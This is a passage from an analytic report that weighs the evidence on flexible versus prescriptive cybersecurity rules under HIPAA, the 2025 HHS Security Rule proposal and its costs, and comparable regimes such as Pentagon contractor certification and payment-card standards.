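Breaches fell nearly four times as fast in the other sectors as under HIPAA. Thaw interpreted the slower fall as a sign that HIPAA had worked, because organisations that already had decent security would have less left to fix. On this interpretation, flexible and specific rules together may be up to four times as effective as specific rules alone.

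The data do not show whether an organisation that fixes little has little left to fix. Comparing breaches per organisation would help, but Thaw had only the number of breaches. By the end of 2010, health and finance had as many breaches a month as all other sectors combined. That does not suggest unusually good security, though the two sectors also hold more sensitive data.

The figure of four also comes from comparing absolute declines. The other sectors began with about twice as many breaches a month, so the same percentage fall would have been about twice as large in absolute terms. Their count fell by about 63%, compared with about 28% in health and finance, a ratio of a little over two.

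Thaw attributes the weak trend in health and finance to a few unusual months. The new federal duty to report health breaches, which began in autumn 2009, is another likely cause. It would have increased the number of reported health breaches and weakened the trend even if security was improving.

Thaw also had no group subject only to flexible rules, because the state laws covered health and finance too. Brad Greenwood of George Mason University and Paul Vaaler of the University of Minnesota later found that those laws had little or no effect on security, according to SoS-VO's *Mason Research Reveals Massive Failures in US Cybersecurity Laws*. If that is right, something else caused the fall after 2008.

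### What security chiefs said about both kinds of rule

Thaw's interviews are more useful than the regression for understanding how each kind of rule works inside an organisation. In 2008 and 2009 Thaw and colleagues interviewed the heads of information security at nine large organisations, five of them in health care or related businesses. Five of the nine brought up the state breach laws without being asked. One health care organisation had encrypted 40,000 laptops in a very short time because of those laws. The Security Rule already listed encryption as addressable but had not had that effect.

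The speed had a drawback. A health care security chief said that breach laws had shifted the organisation's investment from building up defences against sophisticated network attacks "essentially to crypto" (encryption). Thaw compares this to locking the vault door and leaving the back window open, a concern borne out as hacking grew.

All the security chiefs from health and finance valued the freedom to choose security measures under the federal rules. But they also said that, because regulators had not defined "reasonable", they could not justify requests to their managers for more money or for burdensome security practices. They worked for large organisations with technical staff, so their views are weak evidence of what a small clinic does with the same freedom.

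### Encryption and publicised data losses

In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, the economists Miller and Tucker (2011) tested a specific technology, encryption. They followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008, using the Open Security Foundation's list of publicised breaches and an annual survey of hospitals' technology by the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS). In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicised breach.

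Hospitals with encryption software had more publicised breaches than hospitals without it. After Miller and Tucker controlled for each hospital's size, finances, other software, state and year, the difference was 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.65.

Hospitals with more to lose may be more likely to buy encryption, which could produce this result even if encryption worked. To account for this, Miller and Tucker used differences between state breach laws. By their count, 26 states excused organisations from notifying people about lost encrypted data even if the thief also had the key. This gave hospitals there a reason to encrypt that was unrelated to their own risks. The share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% to 52% in states with this blanket exemption, and from 50% to 54% in states whose laws lacked it.

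When Miller and Tucker used the exemption to isolate encryption that the law had prompted, the estimated increase in breaches grew to 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.9. They checked the method on states whose breach laws left out hospitals. The exemption did not increase encryption in those states, as expected if the law was the cause elsewhere.

The larger estimate is hard to believe. About half of the hospitals had encryption in an average year, so an increase of 1.5 points would mean that encryption caused about 40% of all publicised breaches. The smaller estimate implies about 10%.

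The increase came from lost equipment and fraud, not from theft. Miller and Tucker speculate that staff take less care of a laptop they believe is encrypted and that managers relax access controls. In one 2006 case, a thief took a laptop with the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car. The data were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

The study's main weakness is its measure of harm. A lost laptop counts as a breach whether or not anyone could read the files, and Miller and Tucker say that encryption very likely limits the harm when data are stolen. The survey asked only whether a hospital used encryption, so a hospital with one encrypted server gave the same answer as one that had encrypted every device. The data included only eight hacking cases, too few to analyse.

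The study is therefore a poor test of a rule such as "encrypt every portable device". It comes closer to testing a requirement for only "a mechanism", the wording that the Fifth Circuit read narrowly in the M.D. Anderson case. Its evidence suggests that owning encryption software is a weak indicator of how well a hospital protects its data.

Miller and Tucker's results on adoption are more convincing than their results on breaches. Unlike the federal exemption for encrypted data, the state exemptions began at different times and in only some states, and hospitals responded to them.

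### Buying security before and after a breach

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, asked whether security tools work better when organisations buy them before a breach than after one. They studied 2,386 health care organisations from 2005 to 2009 and estimated each one's hazard, or its risk of a breach at a given time if it had not yet had one.

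One version of the analysis used industry estimates to price each organisation's tools. Each extra unit of spending before a breach reduced the hazard by about 4%. Spending after a breach reduced it by 0.2%, which chance could easily explain. Investment was also more effective against outside attackers than against insiders, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, concluded that investing early gives organisations better protection at lower cost.

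Kwon and Johnson also compared organisations under legal pressure to invest with those that were not. Under legal pressure, the benefit of each extra unit of early spending shrank from about 4% to less than 1%. They infer that voluntary investment works better, since an organisation trying to satisfy a mandate may not analyse its own threats. This inference supports flexible rules.

The same results also support the law, because the hazard was 79% lower for organisations under legal pressure before any spending is counted. A law that brought all organisations up to a basic level would produce both findings, since it would leave fewer breaches for extra spending to prevent.

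The comparison between early and late buyers has a built-in bias. Late buyers invested in response to a breach, so they had already shown that they were vulnerable. Kwon and Johnson correct statistically for this selection bias, but the correction is only as good as their model of who invests and when.

An earlier study of 243 hospitals, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), found that compliance made no difference to actual security where security operations were already mature. Kroll (2014), the security company whose surveys with HIMSS supplied the data, reports that compliance did improve protection among the hospitals with the weakest security. The hospitals rated their own compliance, and Kroll sells security services, so these findings need better support. If they hold, a list of required measures is most useful for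 organisations that would otherwise do little to protect their data.

### Tools that hospitals own but do not use well

The largest of these studies, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), examined more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. The researchers counted how many of ten security tools each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. Hospitals with more tools had more breaches, though the researchers had expected fewer.

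Angst and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of hospital. A "substantive" adopter builds a tool into its daily work, while a "symbolic" adopter buys it mainly to look responsible to regulators and the public. Surveys can't reveal this difference, so the researchers used a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. The link between tools and breaches grew stronger each year in the group they call symbolic and showed no significant change in the substantive group.

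Hospitals in the symbolic group tended to be older, smaller, for-profit or religious, and part of small hospital systems. Teaching hospitals were more often in the substantive group. This gives some support to the idea that poor security results from a lack of expertise and money, because large systems can train staff and offer technical help to their members.

The study has a serious circularity problem. The model grouped hospitals by their breach records, so it is no surprise that one group had more breaches. The label "symbolic" comes from the theory and the type of hospital in the group, and nobody checked how any hospital used its tools.

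The symbolic group must also be small. By 2013 its estimated risk of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher than the substantive group's, but only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. Both figures can be right only if the symbolic group included no more than about one hospital in 18. Symbolic adoption may be more common than that, but these data do not show it.

When a hospital system had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it against every hospital in the system, because most systems share an index of patients. They found 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while Kwon and Johnson found 234 in the same databases. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37 in 2007. These swings probably reflect breaches at a few large chains more than any change in security.

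Despite these weaknesses, the idea of symbolic adoption points to a risk under both kinds of rule. A hospital can meet a prescriptive requirement by installing the named tool even if it ignores the tool's alerts, and it can meet a flexible one with a risk analysis that nobody reads.

### Attesting to security standards

*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage of the payment programme for electronic records, which included a security risk analysis, with similar hospitals that had not yet done so. It then compared how breaches changed in each group.

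Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

The main weakness of this comparison is that hospitals chose when to attest. Matching hospitals by size and type does not ensure that they were equally well managed. Attesting hospitals were also installing new record systems, and staff learning the new software might have temporarily caused more accidents, regardless of the hospital's security commitments. The short-lived gain against outsiders is consistent with the narrow risk analyses that providers in the programme gave OCR's auditors.

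### What hospitals installed when the choice was theirs

Hospitals adopted more security tools while the Security Rule left most technical measures up to them. In the HIMSS survey data that Angst and colleagues used, the average hospital had 1.0 of the ten tools in 2005, 2.9 in 2009 and 4.6 in 2012, but only 3.9 in 2013. The number of hospitals in the data grew from 3,998 to 5,882, so part of the change reflects which hospitals answered. The overall increase still supports HHS's expectation that better technology would spread without a change to the rule.

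Encryption spread slowly. By 2008, three years after most hospitals had to comply with the Security Rule, only 57% of the hospitals in Miller and Tucker's sample used any encryption. Cost is a weak excuse for the hospitals that used none. Kwon and Johnson put the price of encryption at about $24 per user over three years, the lowest of the six tools they priced, compared with about $355 for intrusion detection. Part of the growth in encryption came from the state exemptions, so not all of it can be credited to flexible rules.

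Hospitals were not clearly worse than other businesses at encrypting data. Miller and Tucker cite a survey of 655 information technology professionals in which an average of 43% of businesses encrypted their databases. That survey's question was narrower than the one HIMSS asked, so the results of the two surveys are only roughly comparable.

Some answers to the HIMSS survey are hard to believe. Between 2005 and 2008, an average of only 59% of hospitals reported having a firewall, the basic barrier between an internal network and the internet. Some of the others probably had one but did not list it. If hospitals left out firewalls, they may also have left out encryption, which would make its true adoption higher than reported. Hospitals might also have claimed tools that they barely used.

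The survey covers hospitals but not independent clinics, which make up much of the sector. It also underrepresents small hospitals. The hospitals that Miller and Tucker could not match to the survey averaged 137 beds, compared with 215 for those they could match.

### Why the studies disagree

Kwon and Johnson found that organisations with more security tools had fewer breaches. Angst and colleagues found that hospitals with more tools had more breaches, although both teams used HIMSS data and the same lists of breaches.

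Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Angst and colleagues scored each hospital by the average number of tools it had over all the years in the data, so a hospital that bought five tools because of a breach would count as a heavy investor that had suffered one. They found little change when they compared tools in one year with breaches in later years, but Kwon and Johnson deal with the problem more directly by separating early purchases from late ones.

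Better detection is another likely reason that good security can look harmful in the data. A hospital with intrusion detection will notice intrusions that a hospital without it misses, and each one can become a reported breach. Angst and colleagues suggest instead that publicity about new security tools attracts hackers. None of the studies could observe breaches that nobody discovered.

None of the studies compares a flexible security rule with a prescriptive one. Almost every US hospital has been under the same Security Rule since 2005, so the studies could compare only other things that varied, such as state notification laws, payments for attestation and the hospitals' own purchases. Thaw compared different sectors, but health and finance differ from retailers and universities in many ways besides their security rules.

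A proper test of prescriptive against flexible requirements would require one group of hospitals to adopt a named measure, such as multi-factor authentication, and let a similar group choose its own measures. Testers would then attack both groups, as the Inspector General's testers did at three hospitals, so that the result would not depend on which hospitals noticed their own breaches. This design would not work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them to divide into groups.

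## The attempt to replace flexibility with fixed requirements

In January 2025, after enforcing a mostly flexible Security Rule for almost twenty years, HHS proposed to make nearly every measure in it compulsory. Congress and HHS had tried gentler methods first. HHS made the proposal without waiting for a controlled test comparing flexible and prescriptive rules.

### Rewards and voluntary goals

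In January 2021 Congress amended the HITECH Act to reward organisations that follow "recognized security practices". Each organisation chooses its own practices from sources such as NIST guidance and the health care practices that HHS developed with industry under section 405(d) of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015. If an organisation can show that it had these practices in place for the previous 12 months, OCR must take them into account when it sets a fine, negotiates a settlement or carries out an audit. OCR may not raise a penalty because an organisation lacks them.

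Little is known about how much difference this has made, partly because organisations have no reason to show OCR their practices until an investigation or audit begins. The reward is weak for most organisations because the penalties it reduces are rare. Even cancelling the imaginary clinic's whole expected payment to OCR would save it only about $500 a year. A large insurer facing a settlement of several million dollars has more to gain.

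HHS published its voluntary Cybersecurity Performance Goals in January 2024, with no reward for meeting them or penalty for missing them. Ten are "essential" and ten "enhanced". Like a prescriptive rule, they name measures, including multi-factor authentication, strong encryption and separate accounts for administrators. HHS announced its proposal for a compulsory rule less than a year later, on 27 December 2024, too soon to tell whether the goals would have worked. In the proposal, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), HHS called such guidance helpful but not instructive enough to bring organisations into compliance.

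### How HHS explained the failures

HHS concluded that many organisations had read "addressable" as "optional" and left out measures that were reasonable for them, and that some had ignored the broader standards those measures belonged to. HHS also thought that organisations had looked mainly at cost and neglected the other factors, including the risk to patients' data. It cited a 2021 survey of health care security staff in which only half said their organisations encrypted data in transit throughout, and 73% said theirs still had outdated operating systems.

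In 2013 a commenter asked HHS to drop the addressable category as ambiguous, and HHS refused because it thought this would make the rule less flexible. In 2003 it had also decided not to require an inventory of equipment and software, because it assumed organisations would realise that they could not analyse their risks without one. Over nearly 20 years of enforcement, organisations routinely failed to make an inventory, and investigators often found that an organisation did not know where all its patient data were.

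The misreading of "addressable" explains only some of the failures. Risk analysis was always required, yet most organisations failed it in the 2016–2017 audits, which HHS cites in support of its proposal. The proposal would spell out what a risk analysis must contain, which might help organisations that had tried and misunderstood the task but would do much less for those that had made little or no effort.

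The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises HHS, had recommended a milder change. Organisations would no longer have been able to do nothing about a measure, but could still have adopted a documented, reasonable alternative to it. The committee also wanted a short list of minimum measures, including multi-factor authentication, offline backups and an end to default passwords. HHS instead chose to make almost every measure mandatory.

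### What the proposal would require

Under the proposal, an organisation could no longer choose whether to carry out a measure, only how. HHS would keep the four factors for choosing measures and add a fifth: how well a measure helps the organisation withstand an attack and recover from it.

| Subject | Current rule | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Addressable | All patient data, stored and in transit |
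| Multi-factor authentication | Not mentioned | All relevant systems, and any change to a user's privileges |
| Inventory and network map | Not mentioned | Written, updated at least yearly |
| Risk analysis | No set interval | At least yearly |
| Scans for known weaknesses | Not mentioned | At least every six months |
| Simulated attacks (penetration tests) | Not mentioned | At least yearly |
| Recovery after a loss of data | A plan, with no time limit | Critical systems restored within 72 hours |
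| Compliance audit | Periodic evaluation | Yearly, against every standard and specification |
| Contractors | Written assurances | Written assurances and yearly written verification |

HHS disagreed with the Fifth Circuit's reading of "a mechanism" in the M.D. Anderson case, but it also changed the rule's verbs to prevent another such ruling. Organisations would have to "deploy" technical controls, which means having them in operation throughout the organisation. Three unencrypted devices would then be a violation, whatever the hospital's policy said.

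The exceptions restore some of the old discretion under tighter conditions. An organisation could go without encryption or multi-factor authentication on equipment that does not support it, if it had a written plan to move the data to newer equipment and carried it out within a reasonable time. Neither requirement would apply while an emergency made it infeasible. Whether a medical device was exempt would depend mainly on when the manufacturer applied for approval and whether it still supports the device. Patients could ask for unencrypted copies of their own records after a warning about the risk. For most exceptions, the organisation's security official would have to approve substitute protections and review them at least once a year.

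At the imaginary clinic, the check-in terminal would need encryption even though it holds only one day's appointments. The old server could stay unencrypted for a while if substitute safeguards protected it, but the clinic would have to plan its replacement. The office manager who had bought the lock would probably also be the security official who judged whether those safeguards were adequate.

The proposal would do far less to change who checks compliance. HHS praised the objectivity of independent auditors, but its proposal would let organisations carry out the yearly compliance audit themselves. A contractor's verification would need a signed certification and an analysis by someone with cybersecurity expertise, who could be the contractor's own employee. HHS noted that some contractors are so powerful that clients feel unable to refuse their services. Such a client could have little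 means of challenging the certification. HHS also did not budget for more inspections of its own. It identified no new enforcement costs and expected fewer breaches to free its investigators' time.

### Costs and the break-even estimate

HHS estimated that the changes would cost $9.3 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four. Half of the first-year cost would fall on about 742,000 employers that sponsor health plans and receive patient data from them. These employers are not regulated entities, but their plans would have to require them to follow the Security Rule's safeguards. The other half, $4.66 billion, would fall on 1.8 million regulated entities. The table shows the largest costs for these entities.

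| Task | Assumed time per organisation | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revise policies and procedures | 3.5 hours | $1,108 million |
| Divide the network into separate segments | 4.5 hours | $984 million |
| Carry out a penetration test | 3 hours | $656 million |
| Audit compliance | 2 hours | $437 million |
| Introduce multi-factor authentication | 1.5 hours | $328 million |
| Revise contracts with contractors | 1 hour | $309 million |
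| Update staff training | 2 hours | $252 million |
| Analyse safeguards for clients (contractors only) | 2 hours | $240 million |

HHS's assumptions add up to 19.5 hours of work and about $2,400 for a small clinic in the first year. These averages allow for organisations already doing some of the work. Security experts who commented on the proposal thought HHS had badly underestimated the time a thorough penetration test takes, according to the trade site HIT Consultant.

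HHS did not estimate the cost of encrypting data or drawing up an inventory because it considered both already expected under the current rule. This leaves out the cost to the hypothetical clinic, which had documented a reason for leaving its server unencrypted and would now need a $60,000 system. Spread over ten years, that is $6,000 a year, compared with HHS's average of $1,235 for all the quantified duties together.

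More than half of the regulated entities' first-year cost would go to policies, contracts, training, audits and certificates. Multi-factor authentication, which Change Healthcare's portal lacked, accounts for 7%, so a rule requiring only that measure would have been comparatively cheap by HHS's figures.

HHS calculated how many breaches the proposal would have to prevent to pay for itself, but did not predict how many it would prevent. It divided the regulated entities' yearly cost of $2.25 billion by $498, an industry estimate of the cost of each breached record, and got a threshold of 4.5 million people a year. That is 7% of the people affected in a year with many victims and 16% in a year with few. Counting breaches instead of people gives a much higher threshold, a 30% to 59% reduction in large breaches.

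The lower range is too favourable. Change Healthcare's breach affected 192.7 million people and cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024, or about $16 per person. At $498 per record, it would have cost $96 billion. Applying the cost per record of ordinary breaches to a huge one greatly exaggerates the savings from preventing it. The estimate based on the number of breaches is more believable, although its average of $11.1 million per breach also looks high, given that the median large breach affects fewer than 4,000 people.

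The calculation also leaves out the employers' share of the cost, which is about $4.55 billion a year, or two-thirds of the total. HHS had some reason to omit it, since breach reports come from regulated entities and not from employers. But HHS therefore has no estimate of benefits to weigh against the larger part of the cost. With that share included, the number of large breaches would have to fall by 91% to offset the cost, even in a year with many breaches.

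Other parts of HHS's analysis support the proposal. HHS estimated that measures such as encryption, testing and multi-factor authentication would cut the cost of each large breach by 23.6%. If so, regulated entities would break even with only about 9% fewer breaches in a busy year, or 46% fewer in a quiet one. HHS also left out of its estimates the harm to patients and to other organisations, such as the doctors who could not submit claims while Change was offline. The proposal could therefore be worth its cost, but HHS's headline range of 7% to 16% does not establish that.

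### The objections and HHS's answers

The proposal received nearly 5,000 comments, about twice as many as the original rule did in 1998. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) reports that about 100 health care organisations, led by CHIME, an association of health care technology executives, asked HHS in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal.

Critics worried most about small and rural providers, which have the oldest systems and the fewest security staff and so would be most affected by the costs HHS had not estimated. The HIPAA Journal argues that many providers would have to take the money from patient care. HHS had considered exempting small and rural providers from penetration tests, which would have saved about $266 million a year. It decided against this because around 90% of providers are small, and it feared that exempt providers would think they could spend less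 on security and that criminals would target them. It pointed to a rural hospital in Illinois that closed partly because a cyberattack had stopped it from billing insurers for months. It also suggested cloud-based record systems and free government scanning services.

These are good reasons to include small providers, but they do not show that small providers can afford the rule. On affordability, HHS argued that $1,235 a year would exceed 3% of revenue only for a business earning less than $41,167. That argument depends on the accuracy of the $1,235 figure.

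Another complaint was that organisations would have only 240 days from publication to comply, compared with more than two years for the original rule. HHS replied that most of the duties already existed, so a longer period was not justified, though it would have allowed up to a year after the rule took effect to revise existing contracts. Yet HHS had proposed the rule because so many organisations were not meeting those duties, and those furthest behind would have the most work to do in the same 240 days.

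The objection to rigidity is stronger than the deadline suggests. HHS considered letting organisations replace multi-factor authentication if something better came along, but could not describe an unknown technology precisely enough to write the exception. It promised to revisit the requirement if a more secure method emerged, but that promise is hard to rely on because HHS last revised the Security Rule in 2013. A detailed list of measures fixed that year would still be in force. Frontier developers could easily absorb costs on the scale HHS estimated for a hospital, but an outdated list of fixed measures would be a serious problem for them too.

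Some in the industry were open to requirements that named specific measures. When HHS asked for views in 2022, several commenters wanted a single set of clear standards and a higher minimum. HIMSS, the health technology association that conducted the hospital surveys, asked HHS to align its 2025 proposal more closely with NIST's framework and the voluntary performance goals. Much of the dispute was about how many measures HHS would require and how long organizations would have to comply.

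### How undefined phrases bring discretion back

The proposed duty to encrypt all patient data would still leave organisations to judge which encryption methods qualify. The method would have to be consistent with "prevailing cryptographic standards", a phrase that HHS chose not to define in the regulation. In the preamble, HHS explains that the phrase means standards that are widely accepted and recommended by authoritative sources when the organisation analyses its risks. The organisation would have to decide which sources are authoritative and whether their advice still prevails. Passwords would similarly have to follow the current recommendations of authoritative sources, which HHS also left unnamed.

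The EHR Association, the trade group for companies that sell electronic record systems, objected to this wording in November 2026. Its *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) argues that organisations would have to guess what compliance means and that enforcement would be uneven. HHS had left the terms open to keep the rule technology-neutral, but the group points out that HHS has long named particular NIST publications in its breach notification guidance. The vendors have an interest in the outcome because their software would have to meet the standard, but they are right about the precedent.

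If OCR fined a hospital for weak encryption under the proposal, each side could bring an expert with a different authoritative source, much like the rival experts who troubled the court in the LabMD case. The dispute would be narrower than under the current rule, though, which lets the two sides argue over whether a device needed encryption at all. Under the proposal they could argue only over the quality of the encryption, so a laptop with none would be an easy case.

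A rule that names a specific publication removes doubt about what is required, but the rule then goes out of date, as HHS's breach notification guidance has. The EHR Association proposes naming a source that someone keeps up to date, and it prefers the section 405(d) programme, which already counts towards recognised security practices. This works only if someone funds the source's upkeep, and by the association's own account the programme has published nothing new since 2024 and last updated its main documents in 2023.

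Other parts of the proposal also use open-ended wording. Organisations would have to divide their networks in a "reasonable and appropriate manner", close network ports in line with their own risk analysis, and remove software they judge unnecessary. Only a few duties, such as the 72-hour recovery time and the testing intervals, would leave almost nothing to interpret.

### Delay

HHS published the proposal two weeks before a change of administration. In September 2025, the government's regulatory agenda still listed May 2026 as the date for final action. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the next edition moved the date to July 2027 and listed the rule as a "long-term action". These dates are estimates and do not bind HHS.

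The 2003 framework, with its addressable specifications, remains in force, although many web pages wrongly describe the new Security Rule as final. The final rule that HHS issued in November 2026 changes the Privacy Rule, as shown in Alder's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (2026) and the Government Accountability Office's December 2026 notice, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

Lawyers tracking the rule expect a narrower version. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will finalise only the less controversial proposals that reduce risk the most, and Troutman Pepper Locke thinks HHS will most likely issue a materially revised rule. The record vendors want HHS to publish a new proposal before any final rule, though the EHR Association acknowledges in *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) that waiting has drawbacks. The Privacy Rule changes took almost six years from proposal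 to final rule. At that pace, HHS would finish the Security Rule at the end of 2030.

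## What stricter and independently checked regimes show

If HHS issues a stricter Security Rule, evidence of its effects will take years to build. Critics of HIPAA want it to name the required measures and have outsiders check them, and other US security regimes have already tried both changes. This table sorts several regimes by how they word their requirements and who judges compliance.

| | The organisation judges itself | Someone else checks |
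|---|---|---|
| **Flexible requirements** | HIPAA Security Rule; FTC rule for financial firms before 2023 | High-risk chemical plants until 2023 |
| **Prescriptive requirements** | Defence contractors; most merchants that take cards; FTC rule since 2023 | The largest merchants that take cards; electric grid operators |

A regime that differs from the Security Rule only in wording, or only in checking, is more informative than one that differs in both.

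### Named controls on the contractor's word

The Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies. Many hold sensitive but unclassified information, and since 2016 the department has required them to apply 110 security requirements from a NIST publication. These requirements, which include multi-factor authentication, are much more specific than the Security Rule. But for years the department accepted contractors' word that they had complied, so its system differed from HIPAA mainly in how the requirements were written.

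The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) tested that arrangement. Auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the contractor held no sensitive information, or the contractor kept the information on government systems. At the remaining nine, they found deficiencies in areas including multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, fixing known vulnerabilities, protecting data on removable media, and reviewing system activity.

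A fault at every contractor is weaker evidence against self-assessment than it seems, because a company with a 95% chance of meeting each of 110 independent requirements would meet all of them only about once in 280 tries. The auditors also did not pick the contractors at random, so nine cases cannot give a failure rate. The faults count against self-assessment because they were so basic. Some defence contractors still fell short on multi-factor authentication, which had been an explicit duty for about three years.

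The department was partly to blame. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying security, did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information, and failed to mark some documents as sensitive. A contractor that does not know it holds protected information will not apply even a clear rule to it. Similarly, many hospitals told KPMG they were unaware of HIPAA requirements.

The audit also showed that a named control can leave much unspecified. The NIST list requires complex passwords and a limit on failed logins but sets no numbers. The auditors wanted passwords of at least 15 characters, and accounts that lock after 15 idle minutes or three failed logins. The department's chief information officer refused, arguing that federal regulations barred the department from requiring more than the list did. The auditors disagreed. In May 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General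 still listed two of the audit's recommendations as open, including one addressed to the chief information officer.

Specific wording alone did not ensure that contractors put well-known security measures in place, even when they risked losing government business. The wording may still have helped, since nobody knows how the same contractors would have done under a rule as loose as HIPAA's.

### The move to outside assessment, and its suspension

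The audit led the department to change who does the checking. From the end of November 2020, contracting officers had to verify that contractors met the NIST requirements, but only for new or extended contracts, as the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* pointed out. The larger change was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the department set up in 2020 and simplified after companies complained about its cost and complexity. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels:

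| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Planned assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | By the contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | By an accredited outside firm every three years, or by the contractor if the information is not defence-related |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 110, plus 24 more | By government assessors every three years |

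The 110 requirements at Level 2 stayed the same and only the checking changed, so the programme was the closest thing available to an experiment on independent verification.

Self-assessments under the programme began in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to become a general condition of Level 2 contracts a year later. The department suspended that second phase on 13 July 2026, before it could produce results. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blaming "prohibitive compliance costs" and the burden on small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, also cites a shortage of assessors.

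The shortage was predictable. In its 2024 rule the department expected about 77,000 companies to need an outside assessment. By December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. Once the programme was fully running, each firm would have had to assess about 280 companies each year, and each assessor to take part in at least 40 assessments each year. In March 2026 GAO reported that the department had not documented what it would do if the private sector could not meet demand. It also warned that granting waivers would not solve that problem and could defeat the programme's purpose.

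Cost mattered too. In 2021 the department had estimated that an assessment would cost from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. The top figure would be a serious expense for a machine shop with 15 employees, but hardly noticeable for a large weapons manufacturer or a frontier developer.

The contractors' underlying duties did not change. The Department of War's *About CMMC* says that the department will rely on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments while it reviews the programme. Contractors must still enter their results in a government database and affirm every year that they comply, neither of which HIPAA requires. A false affirmation can also lead to a fraud case. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) drew partly on the office's work for the Justice Department's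 Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which pursues contractors that misrepresent their security. The law firm Troutman (2026) told companies to expect amendments removing outside certification from contracts that already required it.

Opinion is divided on what should come next. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked contractors for comments, and that over half supported the pause. Most respondents were companies that would have had to pay for the assessments, so their support is better evidence of the programme's cost than of its effect on security. Davies also criticised the programme for relying on assessments at a single point in time. The objection is fair, because a certificate valid for three years is little evidence of a network's security in its third year, but a self-assessment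 every three years has the same weakness.

The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, notes that the department asked about "optimizing self-attestation capabilities". *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that an association of university technology departments wants more flexible requirements because universities could meet them more easily. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that in late October the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems.

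### Payment cards

The payment card industry has gone further than the Defense Department, combining named measures with outside checks for about two decades. The card companies run the standard through a council, and banks enforce it through their contracts with merchants. The standard has 12 main requirements, each divided into detailed controls and test procedures. Merchants that handle more than about six million transactions a year on one card brand need a yearly on-site assessment. Most smaller merchants assess themselves by questionnaire, and many must also pass a quarterly scan, run by an approved company, for weaknesses visible from the internet. If patients at the imaginary clinic pay by card, the clinic has to follow this standard as well as HIPAA.

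The standard is more flexible than its reputation suggests. A company that cannot meet a requirement because of a genuine technical or business constraint may use a substitute that gives equivalent protection. Since version 4.0 (2022), a company may also choose a "customised approach" and meet a requirement's stated objective in its own way, even if it could meet the requirement as written. It must document its controls, analyse the risk and provide evidence that the controls work. An assessor then designs tests for them. Companies that assess themselves may not use this option, whereas HIPAA lets organisations judge their own substitutes for requirements it classes as addressable.

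Even so, many organisations that passed one card security assessment did not keep up every control until the next. Verizon, whose consultants assess card security, found that 55.4% of organisations were still fully compliant when assessors looked again between yearly validations in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. These organisations were not a random sample, and missing a single control among hundreds counted as a failure, so the figures do not mean that most of them had neglected security.

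Some certified companies suffered large breaches. Assessors validated Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, in April 2008, and in January 2009 it disclosed an intrusion that exposed about 130 million cards. Target, the retailer, was certified in September 2013, and starting in late November thieves stole the details of about 40 million cards from its tills. Target had bought a tool that detected the intruders' software, but its staff did not act on the alerts. This is the kind of symbolic adoption that Angst and colleagues describe.

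The card industry's usual defence is that no breached company has turned out to be compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, but it is nearly impossible to disprove, because after a breach investigators can almost always find a lapsed control on a list of hundreds and treat the company as noncompliant. A better test would compare breach rates at companies that passed with rates at similar companies that did not, with their status recorded before any breach.

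Outside checks also depend on the quality of the people and tools that perform them. Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested this in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020). They built an online shop called BuggyCart, with 35 known security flaws they could switch on and off, and hired companies to scan it, as a merchant would. None of the six scanners they tested fully followed the industry's own scanning guidelines, and some certified the shop while it still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with a lightweight tool of their own and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

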